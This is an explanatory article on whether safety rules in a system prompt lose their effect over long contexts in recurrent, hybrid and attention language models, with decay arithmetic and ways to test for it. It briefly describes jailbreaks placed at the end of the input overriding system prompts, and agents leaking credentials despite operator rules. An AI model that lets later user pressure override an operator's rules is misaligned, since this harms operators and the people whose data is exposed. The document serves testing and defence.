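# Do safety instructions fade over long contexts in recurrent language models?

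## What fading means, and how recurrent, attention and hybrid models store a prompt

A recurrent language model compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, so an instruction at the start of a long text has to share that memory with all the text that follows. Suppose a company sets an AI agent to find faults in its servers and first tells it never to reveal credentials. The agent then reads 100,000 tokens of logs, a few of which contain passwords, and a user asks it to paste the lines that explain last night's crash. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured directly whether a model still obeys such an instruction, by comparing recurrent, hybrid and attention-based models of the same size and training data at increasing text lengths. Anyone who deploys such an agent therefore has to test the particular model they are using.

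A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The context is all the tokens the model has received or written so far. Operators, the people or firms that deploy a model, put their standing instructions in the system prompt, a block of text before the conversation. A safety instruction is a rule in that prompt that limits what the model may do. Its distance is the number of tokens between the rule and the point where the model must obey it. For the agent above, the distance is about 100,000 tokens.

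Models also refuse some requests without any instruction in the context, because training has changed their weights, the numerical parameters that stay the same while the model reads. A model can learn to follow a restriction this way without learning to report it. In the cooking experiments of *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning raised compliance with ingredient restrictions from 4% to 90%, while the score for reporting those restrictions on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A trained restriction has no position in the text, so the model does not get further from it as the context grows. Long contexts may well disturb trained behaviour too, but that is a separate effect and needs its own test.

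Most operators cannot retrain a model, so they have to put their own rules in the prompt. In its announcement of K3, Kimi (2026) warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Kimi advises operators who need firm boundaries to write explicit constraints in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. About three quarters of K3's layers are recurrent.

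Fading is a decline in an instruction's effect on the output as more text follows it, all else being equal. Drift is any observed movement of behaviour away from the instruction during a conversation, whatever the cause. If an agent pastes a password after being told not to, that is drift. To call it fading, a tester has to show that the agent would have refused the same request, from an equally insistent user, had there been less text between the instruction and the request.

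### Where each kind of model keeps the rule

For every token it reads, an attention model, or Transformer, computes a key vector, which serves as an address, and a value vector, which carries content. It stores both in a cache. To produce the next token, each attention layer forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and mixes the values, weighting each by how well its key matches. The entry for the word "never" is as intact after 100,000 tokens as after ten. However, the cache grows with every token. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this growth as a basic bottleneck of the Transformer, which is still the industry's standard design.

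A recurrent model has no such list. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, write its operation as two functions:

s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t),  y_t = G(s_t, x_t)

Here x_t is the incoming token, y_t is the output, and s_t is the state, the fixed-size memory that the model carries from token to token. F computes the new state from the old state and the incoming token, and G computes the output from the new state. An attention model fits this form only if its entire growing cache counts as the state.

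Architectures differ mainly in F. In the Mamba family, a gate computed from the incoming token sets both how much of the old state is kept and how strongly the new token is written, so a log line that the layer writes strongly also erases more of the earlier content. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet, another common design, also has a forgetting gate, but first reads what the state returns for a given key and then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Both designs have a finite memory horizon, which *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (Cao, 2026) traces to the decay rates of the memory's channels.

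The difference is easy to draw if each word counts as one token:

```
Text read         never    reveal   credentials   log      ...   log
Attention layer   [1]      [1-2]    [1-3]         [1-4]    ...   [1-100,003]
Recurrent layer   [S]      [S]      [S]           [S]      ...   [S]
```

The brackets show what a layer holds after each word. The attention layer ends with 100,003 separate entries, and the first three are unchanged. The recurrent layer ends with one block, S, which is the same size as at the start, but every word has changed its contents.

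A hybrid model combines both kinds of layer, usually with several recurrent layers for each attention layer. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lists 60 layers in fifteen groups, each with three recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) layers followed by one attention layer. Each recurrent layer has 64 heads, each with a state of 128 × 128 numbers, so the 45 recurrent layers hold about 47 million numbers, however long the text. The fifteen attention layers together add 15,360 numbers to their cache for each token. The cache becomes larger than the recurrent state after 3,072 tokens and is about 33 times as large at 100,000 tokens, so the recurrent layers must compress long texts heavily. These sizes don't show how well either part preserves a rule, since a ten-word sentence needs very little room.

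Developers accept that compression because it makes models faster. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement reports that, at a context of 256,000 tokens, the model's generation throughput is 7.2 times that of Qwen3-235B-A22B, an earlier attention model from the same company, though the two also differ in other ways.

Hybrids are now common among the strongest open-weight models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models made mostly of Mamba-2 layers and feed-forward "expert" layers, with a few attention layers. The reports on the two larger members, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), confirm this design. NVIDIA offers Ultra, which has a million-token context, for long-running autonomous agents. Kimi's model card lists the layers of K3, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* records what changed in K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The layer counts below for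 IBM's Granite come from *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), and the description of Falcon-H1 comes from *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Kind | Layers that carry context |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 (up to 13.3 billion parameters) | recurrent | all recurrent |
| Codestral-Mamba (7.3 billion) | recurrent | all Mamba-2 |
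| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | hybrid | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 attention |
| Kimi K3 | hybrid | 69 Kimi Delta Attention (recurrent), 24 attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | hybrid | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 sparse attention |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, Super, Ultra | hybrid | mostly Mamba-2, a few attention |
| Granite-4.0-H (1B and 7B) | hybrid | 36 Mamba-2, 4 attention |
| Falcon-H1 | hybrid | Mamba and attention side by side in each block |
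| Qwen3-235B-A22B, GPT-OSS-120B | attention | all attention |

Despite its name, Kimi Delta Attention is a recurrent layer, as is any layer that its makers call "linear attention". The pure recurrent models in the table are far smaller than the leading hybrids, so the practical question for most operators is what happens to a rule in a model with both kinds of memory.

### Three failures that look alike

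When the agent pastes the password, the transcript alone does not show why. The rule may be gone from the model's memory. It may still be in memory, but the computation that produces the answer fails to retrieve it. Or the model may retrieve the rule but give more weight to something else, such as the user's latest demand or a trained habit of answering in full.

State size only partly explains why information disappears from a recurrent model's memory, though people who worry about this usually blame it. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models a name and then a long phonebook in which to find that person's number. Because the name came first, the models needed to keep only one entry, yet accuracy fell as the phonebook grew. Putting a one-word flag before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.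 In a variant with professions in place of numbers, small classifiers trained on the state recovered the answer less well without the flag, so the fault lay in what the model had written to the state, not in how it read from it. Boosting the gates on the digits of the right number brought accuracy close to perfect, so the state had enough room for the answer. The experiment tracks a fact that arrives after the instruction and does not test obedience, but it is a reason not to predict retention from state size alone.

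Loss can also be partial. When Afendulev and colleagues left two hybrids with only their recurrent state, the models tended to accept "sunlight" as a word from a list that had contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". They had retained the parts of the words but not how the parts were combined. Park and Yang found that telling the largest RWKV-7 model to remember a person's record raised later recall by 46 points, and that telling it to ignore the record raised recall by 35. Neither result concerns safety rules, but a state that kept "reveal" and "credentials" and lost "never" would be useless to the operator, and a test that checked only for traces of the rule's words would miss the problem.

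An attention model can also lose a rule for reasons unrelated to its architecture. When the context grows too long, agent software often replaces the text with a summary, which is called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) treats the resulting deletion of safety constraints as a separate problem from the dilution of attention in long contexts. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the summaries kept what an agent could re-read from disk and dropped some of the rules it could not. The resulting drift is not fading, because the instruction is no longer in the text.

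Afendulev and colleagues give the clearest case of models that keep a rule in memory but don't follow it. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B an instruction such as "Answer only in French", then kept the attention cache and cleared the recurrent state. The models could still say that they should use French, but they answered ordinary English questions in English, and compliance fell to about 1%. When the models had only the recurrent state, they kept 70–80% of their normal compliance. Clearing half of a model's memory might cause a collapse simply because the model never met that condition in training, so the team also combined the attention cache from one intact context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its facts from the first context and its language from the second.

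These were small synthetic tasks about language and persona, with no long stretch of text in between. The experiments did not test safety rules, but if those work the same way, a hybrid's attention layers would be a poor backup for a rule its recurrent layers had lost.

Zeng and colleagues show one way the two memories depend on each other. In Qwen3.5-9B, recurrent layers build the query that a later attention layer uses to search the cache. When the team disabled the block of recurrent layers just before that attention layer, the share of its attention on the correct entry of an eight-item dictionary fell from 0.83 to 0.06, although the dictionary was still in the cache. Later attention layers recovered the answer in that model, but in the 1-billion-parameter Granite, accuracy fell to zero. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, attention can also miss a rule that is still in the cache. According to Raschka,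 each of its attention layers reads at most 2,048 positions per query, chosen by a learned indexer, so a rule 100,000 tokens back may not be among them.

Clear examples of a model reading a rule and then overriding it are harder to find. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models restated their brief with 97.3% accuracy at the end of conversations in which they had broken its constraints. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) separates recall from compliance in long dialogues for the same reason. As the French example shows, a model can retrieve a rule when asked for it but not use it when writing an ordinary answer. Accurate restatement therefore shows that the rule is still in memory, but not whether the model failed to consult it while answering or consulted it and gave more weight to later text. The ideation study does not establish which occurred.

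Each of these cases needs a different test. To learn whether the rule is gone, a tester can search the current context for it, in case compaction has removed it, and then train a classifier to detect it in the recurrent state. If the rule is still in memory but the model ignores it when answering, the classifier's result is falsely reassuring, and the tester has to alter the memory and see whether the output changes. To test whether later text outweighs the rule, the tester can keep the distance fixed and vary the content, for example by comparing 100,000 tokens of dull logs with 100,000 tokens of a user pressing for the password. If the model gives in to the same pressure after only a hundred tokens, the problem is not fading.

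The remedies also differ. Changing the gates or enlarging the state could help a model that loses the rule, but not one that retrieves the rule and follows the user's request instead. That model needs training in which instructions take priority, or an external filter that blocks credentials. The easiest remedy is to restate the rule shortly before the model must apply it. This may help in all three cases, which makes it attractive to operators but nearly useless for diagnosing which one occurred.

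## Predicting retention in a recurrent layer from its decay rates

Before questioning the agent, a tester can calculate how much of the rule its recurrent layers could still hold. The calculation starts from the layers' gates, the numbers that set how much each layer shrinks its old state when it reads a new token.

Consider one number in the state, a channel. For each token, the layer multiplies the channel's value h by a gate w between 0 and 1, then adds new content u:

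h_t = w_t h_{t−1} + u_t

Cao uses the term diagonal linear recurrence for a layer of such channels, where "diagonal" means that each channel decays separately from the others. Starting from an empty state, the first three steps give:

```
h_1 = u_1
h_2 = w_2 u_1 + u_2
h_3 = w_3 w_2 u_1 + w_3 u_2 + u_3
```

Every token multiplies the whole of the earlier content by one more gate. Of whatever the layer stored at token s, the fraction that remains at token t is therefore the product of all the gates since then:

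R(s,t) = w_{s+1} × w_{s+2} × … × w_t

An item's retention is the fraction of it that remains. If the gate has the same value w at every token, retention after n tokens is w^n. The decay rate is p = −ln w, so retention can also be written as e^(−pn). The timescale, 1/p, is the number of tokens after which about 37% (1/e) of the item remains. The half-life is (ln 2)/p, or about 0.69 of the timescale.

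| Constant gate | Half-life (tokens) | Kept after 1,000 | Kept after 10,000 | Kept after 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% | 0.005% | almost nothing |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.99999 | 69,314 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999993 | about 99,000 | 99% | 93% | 50% |

For a channel to keep half of the rule through the agent's 100,000 tokens of logs, its gate must average about 0.999993. A gate of 0.999 would keep almost nothing. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so a gate of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1, which would mean no decay. A tester should therefore add up the logarithms of the gates in higher precision and convert the total to a retention at the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do much the same in *Stuffed Mamba* to compute a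 product of many gates.

Trained models have gates at both extremes. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 15 memory heads of identical design. On held-out text, the accumulated gates of six heads gave timescales of 1 to 3 tokens, and those of the other nine gave 5 to 322. The paper labels these figures half-lives, but they are the times for retention to fall to 1/e. None of those heads could carry a rule across 100,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues looked at eight heads in one layer of a Mamba-2 model and found three that still kept more than 99.7% of the first token after 8,000 tokens. At that average rate, the half-life exceeds 1.8 million tokens, and 96% would remain after 100,000. A tester needs the retention of each head separately, because an average over heads would hide the few with long retention.

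### The curse of memory

A separate question is whether training can produce channels that slow. *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li et al., 2020) studies the simplest case, a linear recurrent network in continuous time. The network must reproduce a target whose output weights an input from time s ago by ρ(s). The network's weighting is always a sum of decaying exponentials. The paper proves that, with enough neurons, such sums can match any target in a broad class, so long memory is possible for these networks.

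A target whose memory fades slowly may take many more neurons to approximate. When the memory falls exponentially, the error shrinks steadily as neurons are added. When it falls more slowly, as s^−(1+ω) with a small ω, the number of neurons used in the proof grows as ω ε^(−1/ω), where ε is the tolerated error. Leaving out constants, this formula gives 100 neurons for an error of 1% at ω = 1, 5,000 at ω = 0.5 and 25 million at ω = 0.25. The formula is an upper bound on the number needed, and Li and colleagues left open whether fewer neurons would be enough.

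Li and colleagues' result on training is firmer. They considered a network that has already fitted the short-term part of its target, but must still learn a part that depends on inputs about 1/ω steps back. They proved that gradient descent then stays on a plateau for a time that grows at least as fast as ω² e^(c/ω) as ω shrinks, for some constant c. This happens because of the same product of gates. An error about a distant input is multiplied by the network's own decay before it reaches the recurrent weights, so they get almost no signal to slow that decay. The proof assumes random, uncorrelated inputs, unlike those in text, but Li and colleagues saw similar plateaus in nonlinear networks.

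*Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Li, 2023) proved that if increasingly large recurrent networks with tanh-like activations can stably approximate a target, the target's own memory must decay exponentially. Stable approximation means that small changes to the weights do not make the error jump. The proof also assumes that the weights stay bounded and that the networks with slightly changed weights all forget in a uniform way. *StableSSM* (Wang and Li, 2023) proved the corresponding result for state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, when training adjusts the decay rates directly.

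These proofs depend mostly on stability, and a single gate shows why. Suppose training adjusts w directly and reaches 0.999993. Increasing w by 0.00001 gives 1.000003, which makes the channel grow with every token instead of decaying. The more slowly a channel decays, the smaller the error needed to make it grow. Suppose instead that training adjusts a number a, and the layer computes w = exp(−e^a). Every value of a gives a gate between 0 and 1, so the channel always decays. The half-life of 100,000 tokens corresponds to a ≈ −11.9, and a change of 0.1 in a changes the half-life by only about 10%.

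This substitution is a stable reparameterisation, and it removes much of the curse. Wang and Li proved that it lets linear networks stably approximate any linear target of the kind Li and colleagues studied, including targets with slowly decaying memory. The proof covers only changes to the recurrent weights. Mamba-2 computes its gates through this kind of exponential, so the theorems give no reason to think that it cannot learn slow channels. The heads that Chen and colleagues measured show that it does learn them.

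Wang and Xue (2023), in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, proved that stacking state-space layers with nonlinear functions between them still leaves a memory that eventually decays exponentially. That decay could take hold after 500 tokens or five million, depending on the slowest useful channel, so an operator can't predict from this result alone whether the agent will lose its rule by the end of the logs.

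### Many timescales in one layer

A layer with many channels can forget much more gradually than any single channel. For example, six channels could have timescales of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000 tokens, each weighted by one over the square root of its timescale. Their sum closely follows a power law in which each tenfold increase in distance divides the trace by about 3.2. Every column in this table starts at 100% at a distance of ten tokens.

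| Distance (tokens) | One channel, timescale 1,000 | Six channels together | Exact power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 91% | 31% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | almost nothing | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost nothing | 0.00006% | 0.3% |

Up to its longest decay timescale, a recurrent layer could produce the same gentle retention curve that a later section derives for attention. Beyond that timescale, retention collapses. A test that stops at 10,000 tokens could miss the collapse.

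In work on decay spectra, Cao (2026) studies how a layer should space its timescales, assuming that correlations in text fall off roughly as a power law and that each doubling of the context adds about the same amount of predictive information. Under these assumptions, the best spacing is geometric, with each timescale a fixed multiple of the last, as in the six-channel example. With N channels and a context of T tokens, the error in imitating the power law then shrinks as exp(−cN/log T), for some constant c. If the decay rates are evenly spaced instead, Cao's bound has √T in place of log T. At 100,000 tokens, log T is about 11.5 and √T about 316, so an evenly spaced layer would need about 27 times as many channels to reach the same bound, ignoring constants. Random spacing also wastes channels, because some end up with nearly identical timescales and store nearly the same thing.

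A fixed set of timescales also suits only one context length. In a layer designed for 100,000 tokens, half of the channels have timescales longer than 316 tokens, so they do little to distinguish distances in texts shorter than that. Cao's position-adaptive scaling addresses this by lengthening the timescales as the model reads. The fastest channel keeps a timescale of one token, and the slowest channel's timescale always equals the current position.

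The slowest adaptive channel decays at a rate of 1/j at position j, so the product of its gates from position s to position t is about s/t. A rule at position 50 would retain 0.05% of its strength at position 100,000, whereas a fixed channel with a timescale of 100,000 would retain 37%. Cao's argument that the scaling keeps retention steady holds for distances that are short relative to the current position, which excludes a system prompt at the start of a long context. Retention also depends heavily on the base rate learned in training. At a tenth of the rate assumed here, the adaptive channel would retain 47%.

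Cao tested the full method on two-layer models trained to recall key–value pairs in 512-token sequences and evaluated on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. At the longest length and largest state size, the method raised accuracy from 19% to 25% for Mamba-2, from 39% to 53% for RWKV-7 and from 42% to 48% for Gated DeltaNet. Gated linear attention, a simpler design, did slightly worse on average at that size. The number of pairs grew with sequence length, so these scores reflect both the longer distance and the larger number of pairs. They support the claim that spacing matters, but not any particular forecast of how well a model would retain a single rule over a long context.

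### Retention depends on the text

So far the gate has been constant. In most current models the layer computes it afresh from each token. For one head of Mamba-2 the formula is

w_t = exp(−λ Δ_t)

where λ is fixed after training and Δ_t, the step size, depends on the token. Multiplying the gates together adds up the step sizes, so retention is exp(−λ × the sum of Δ since the item was stored). *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) treats this sum as a clock. Measured on that clock, a head has an exact half-life of ln 2/λ. Measured in tokens, it has one only if the clock runs at a constant speed.

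A head can forget at very different speeds over the same number of tokens, depending on the text. Suppose its gate is 0.999999 on routine tokens and 0.999 on tokens it treats as important. After 10,000 tokens of a log in which one token in a hundred is important, the head keeps 90% of its earlier contents. If half of the tokens are important, it keeps 0.7%. Repetitive filler may therefore make a model look far more reliable than it will be on real logs, so testers should measure the gates on the kind of text the agent will read.

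Ye, Wang and colleagues point out in *LAMB* (2025) that when the step size is close to zero, a Mamba layer neither decays the old state nor adds to it. A Mamba layer that has learned to ignore boilerplate therefore preserves older content as it reads such text. RWKV-7's gate has a narrower range. By the formula Cao gives, it cannot fall below about 0.55, so decay alone never erases a channel in one token.

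The gates in these designs do not take into account what the state already contains. *M²RNN* (2026) notes that the value of its own forget gate, which resembles those of Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, depends on the current input and not on the previous state, unlike in older LSTM networks. A layer therefore cannot adjust its decay based on whether its state holds a safety rule. Deeper layers can partly get around this limit because their input includes the output of earlier layers, which may carry some trace of the rule.

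What the layer stores also depends on the wording. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct the input text from Mamba's hidden states. The reconstructions lost much more of mathematical tokens, organisation names and non-standard dialects of English than of other text. A rule such as "share credentials only with staff of Acme" could in principle survive without its exception for Acme staff, so retention figures for one wording may not apply to another.

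### Recency bias

*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines an earlier token's influence as the derivative of the current output with respect to that token. It proves that in a single layer with diagonal gates strictly between 0 and 1, this influence shrinks at least exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest gate, even when the gates depend on the input. In Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of the influence fell roughly linearly with distance, both before and throughout training.

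Wang and colleagues argue that a jailbreak placed at the end of the input can easily bypass a system prompt in these models, and that fine-tuning may not help because the bias toward recent input is there whatever the weights. Their evidence comes from image classification. They fed 32 × 32 images to several networks one pixel at a time and replaced some pixels with noise. Corrupting the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy by 81%, and corrupting the first 32 cut it by 2%. The Transformer lost 8% when the last 32 were corrupted and 23% when the first 32 were.

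That difference is striking, but it is weak evidence about system prompts, because the networks had learned to classify small images from a token placed after the last pixel and had not been trained to follow instructions. The theorem doesn't establish how long a system prompt's influence lasts either. It guarantees exponential decay for any weights, but the rate depends on the weights. If the largest gate is 0.999999, the bound allows 90% of the original influence to remain after 100,000 tokens. Fine-tuning that slowed decay in a few channels could therefore improve retention considerably without contradicting the theorem.

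*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that, in a controlled recall task, Mamba recalled the first and last items of a sequence better than those in the middle. It attributes the advantage of early items to a small number of long-term channels. In the retrieval test of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, Codestral-Mamba did worse on statements near the beginning of long documents. Both results are compatible with a model in which most channels retain mainly recent text and a few retain the opening. Since a system prompt comes at the start of the context, those few channels may determine whether the model retains it.

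### How the delta rule overwrites

In Gated DeltaNet, and in the related recurrent layers of Kimi K3, the gate is only one of two ways to lose an item. The other is the delta rule, by which each write replaces part of what the state already returned for the new key. For one head of Gated DeltaNet, the update is

S_t = w_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here S is the head's state matrix, k is the key, which has length 1, v is the new value, and β is the write strength, from 0 to 1. Multiplying S by the identity matrix I leaves S unchanged, so the term subtracted from I does the erasing.

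Suppose the state stores the rule under a key r, and the next token writes a new value under a key k. Let c be the overlap between the two keys, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Looking up r then returns w(1 − βc²) of the rule, plus an unwanted share, βc, of the new value. A write under a perpendicular key erases none of the rule. At full strength (β = 1), a write with an overlap of 0.5 erases a quarter of the rule, and a write under the same key replaces it entirely.

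Over a long text these small erasures add up, at a rate that depends on how varied the keys are. A hundred full-strength writes under the same key erase no more than the first. If the keys point in random directions, the rule keeps on average (1 − β/d)^n of its strength after n writes, where β is the write strength and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 128, as in the heads of Qwen3.5, and full-strength writes (β = 1), the half-life is about 88 tokens even if the gate never decays anything. With β = 0.01 it is about 8,900. Server logs are repetitive, so their keys probably cover far fewer directions than random keys, and the real loss should be smaller.

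In a delta-rule layer, the gate's half-life overstates how long a stored instruction lasts, because the layer also loses information through erasing. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* shows this with an edit that speeds up the decay of every gate by a factor κ. With a constant gate of 0.99 and κ = 2, the half-life due to the gate alone drops from 69 tokens to 34.5. The half-life of the stored information shortens by a smaller factor, between 1 and about κ, because the edit does not speed up the erasing. To predict retention in these layers, a tester should multiply the complete update matrices along the text and apply the result to the keys under which the layer stored the instruction.

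The algebra also suggests that the subject of the later text matters more than its length. A message about revealing credentials may well produce keys close to those of the rule about revealing credentials. If it does, a single sentence from the user could overwrite more of the rule than thousands of lines about disk usage. The delta rule is designed to replace an old value with a new one under the same key, and the update does not distinguish an operator's rule from a user's demand. Measurements on a trained model are needed to determine whether related sentences produce overlapping keys.

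### Models that forget too little

Chen and colleagues found that Mamba-2 can also fail because its memory decays too little. The released models they tested were trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, and all but the smallest could find a five-digit number in a text of that length almost perfectly. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did badly or failed completely, even when the number had appeared very recently. Decay cannot explain those failures, because it has little effect on recent tokens.

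Their explanation is interference. When a layer retrieves one item, it also retrieves a little of every other item whose key overlaps with that item's key. A Mamba-2 head has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular keys, so keys must overlap in any long text. If the gates apply little decay, interference from thousands of earlier tokens accumulates until it obscures the item being retrieved. Chen and colleagues saw the mean and variance of some heads' states change abruptly past the training length, mostly because of a few extreme channels.

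Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that old content causes the trouble. Because the state is a weighted sum, they could subtract the exact contribution of everything before a recent window, which improved the model's predictions on long texts without retraining. In another variant, they multiplied every gate by 0.9999 and weakened every write, which also helped. But the window would delete an instruction at the start, and a factor of 0.9999 per token would leave only 0.005% of it after 100,000 tokens, even in a head that would otherwise have kept it perfectly. Average prediction error depends mainly on nearby text, so a developer could reduce it while erasing the system prompt.

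Chen and colleagues argue that training on short texts can produce a model that can't forget, because a large state can hold everything in the text and the model never needs to discard anything. As they trained a model on sequences of 512 tokens, its recall improved within that length but got worse on longer texts. Across several model sizes, the training sequence length needed for robust forgetting rose linearly with state size, by about 5,000 tokens for every million numbers in the state. They studied Mamba-2 most closely and exclude Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 from their claims.

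Ye and colleagues attribute the same long-context failures to decay. Without changing the model's weights, their method makes the channels that carry long-range information skip most of the prompt. It raised the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, from 0.3% to 34% at 16,000 tokens. But a skipped token neither decays the state nor adds to it, so we would expect this gain under either explanation. The subtraction experiment is more specific, and it supports Chen and colleagues' explanation for models running beyond their training length.

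Skipping tokens poses its own risk to safety rules, because the method keeps the tokens most relevant to the last 32 tokens of the prompt. If those last tokens contain a question about last night's crash, the method will rank the lines about the crash highly and may skip a rule about credentials.

A later study, *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), suggests that overload is more a gap in training than a hard limit. It attributes failures on long texts to models reaching states that never occurred during training. After a hundred extra training steps that started from the kinds of states long texts produce, the official Mamba-2 models kept predicting well up to 32,000 tokens. The study again measured prediction error, which can stay low after a model has lost the opening instruction. Still, the result means that two models with the same architecture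 and state size can behave quite differently at 32,000 tokens. A tester therefore needs to know the training length and should check at each distance that the model can still do ordinary tasks, because a broken rule is not evidence of fading if the model fails at those too.

### What decay rates cannot predict

Retention is the fraction of stored information that a layer keeps. The gates do not show how much the layer stored, so a head that keeps 99% may still hold only a faint trace. In the phonebook experiments described earlier, the models failed because they had written the right entry too weakly, although the state had room for it.

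A rule may still be usable when only a small fraction of it remains. Mamba-2 rescales each layer's output to a standard size before passing it on, so shrinking everything in the state equally makes little difference. The rule's influence depends on its strength relative to whatever else the layer retrieves with it. A trace of 0.005% may be usable if nothing overlaps with it and the arithmetic is precise enough, and later layers can amplify it. One layer may also retrieve the rule while reading a log line and include it in its output, which the next layer then stores as if it were new. Accordingly, Wang and Li's bound on memory for a stack of layers includes an extra factor that can grow with distance, although the exponential decay eventually outweighs it.

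A strong trace can also fail to affect the output. Wang and Li note that slow decay is necessary for long-term memory but does not guarantee that the model has a clear record of the earlier input. The output depends on the query that the layer computes from the current token. If the request to paste the log lines produces a query that doesn't match the rule's key, a head that has kept the rule perfectly will contribute nothing to the answer.

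## Predicting how an instruction weakens under attention

After 100,000 tokens of logs, an attention layer's cache still holds the agent's rule intact, but the rule can lose influence through attention dilution. For each new token, the layer divides a fixed amount of attention among a growing number of stored entries.

For each past token j, the layer computes a score s_j, which is higher the better that token's key matches the current query. The softmax function then turns the n scores into weights that add up to 1:

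a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

If all the scores are equal, attention is uniform and every token gets a weight of 1/n. A prompt of P tokens followed by t further tokens then has a share of

P / (P + t)

Suppose the agent's rule is 50 tokens long. If attention is uniform, the rule receives 33% of it after 100 tokens of logs, 4.8% after 1,000, 0.5% after 10,000 and 0.05% after 100,000.

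Trained models rarely spread their attention evenly. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute their own scores. If a head scores the rule's tokens higher than the logs by D, each rule token gets e^D times the weight of a log token. For the rule to get half of a head's attention after 100,000 tokens, D must be about 7.6. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in two Gemma models processing about 4,000 tokens of code. The average gap was 5.7 in the smaller model. At 100,000 tokens, a head with that gap could give our rule at most 13% of its attention, even if every log token got the lowest score. The widest gap in that model was 14.8, which would allow a share above 99.9%.

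A few sharp heads could therefore protect the rule over any length an operator is likely to use, provided that the request produces a query that matches the rule. But Veličković and colleagues prove that if the gap between scores is bounded, every token's weight must eventually fall in proportion to 1/n, so these heads cannot protect the rule in arbitrarily long contexts.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed dilution at up to about a million tokens. They trained a small attention model to find the one document in its context that answers a question. As the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000, the right document's share of one late layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, because material from the wrong documents replaced material from the right one. At 5,000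 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model named it for only 19%. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The test was hard for attention because many of the wrong documents closely resembled the right one and training had used only 256 documents at a time. Routine logs should draw less attention away from a rule about credentials, since they resemble it less.

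### Measuring what remains of a prompt

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures how quickly a prompt's influence declines in small attention models. Xiang runs a model twice, each time with a different prompt followed by the same human-written passage. At each point in the passage, Xiang subtracts one run's hidden state from the other's. The hidden state is the vector that the model has computed for the current token after a given layer. Because the passage is identical in both runs, any difference must come from the prompts. If the model wrote its own continuations, the two texts would differ, and so would the hidden states, even if the model had kept nothing of the prompts.

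The main experiment used 400 pairs of prompts. The prompts in some pairs differed by a single word, while others were paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. For each pair, Xiang averaged the difference over eight passages, which leaves the part that is present regardless of the text that follows. The passages ran to 1,024 tokens for the Pythia models and 2,048 for Qwen2.5.

The difference fell roughly as a power law in distance, t^(−α), where a larger exponent α means faster fading. If attention were uniform and the prompt had no other route of influence, α would be 1 at long distances. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained networks and 0.2 to 0.5 in networks with random weights. Each doubling of the distance therefore left 62–68% of the difference in trained networks and 71–87% in those with random weights. A follow-up paper, *NoHairCache* (Xiang, 2026),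 found mean exponents between 0.60 and 0.66 in five trained models. The exponent for one of these, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, was 0.62, so instruction tuning does not seem to have slowed the decline much.

The size of the change to the prompt affected how large the difference was, but hardly affected how fast it shrank. In the last layer that Xiang measured in Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. If safety rules behave the same way, more forceful wording would strengthen a rule's initial effect without slowing its decline.

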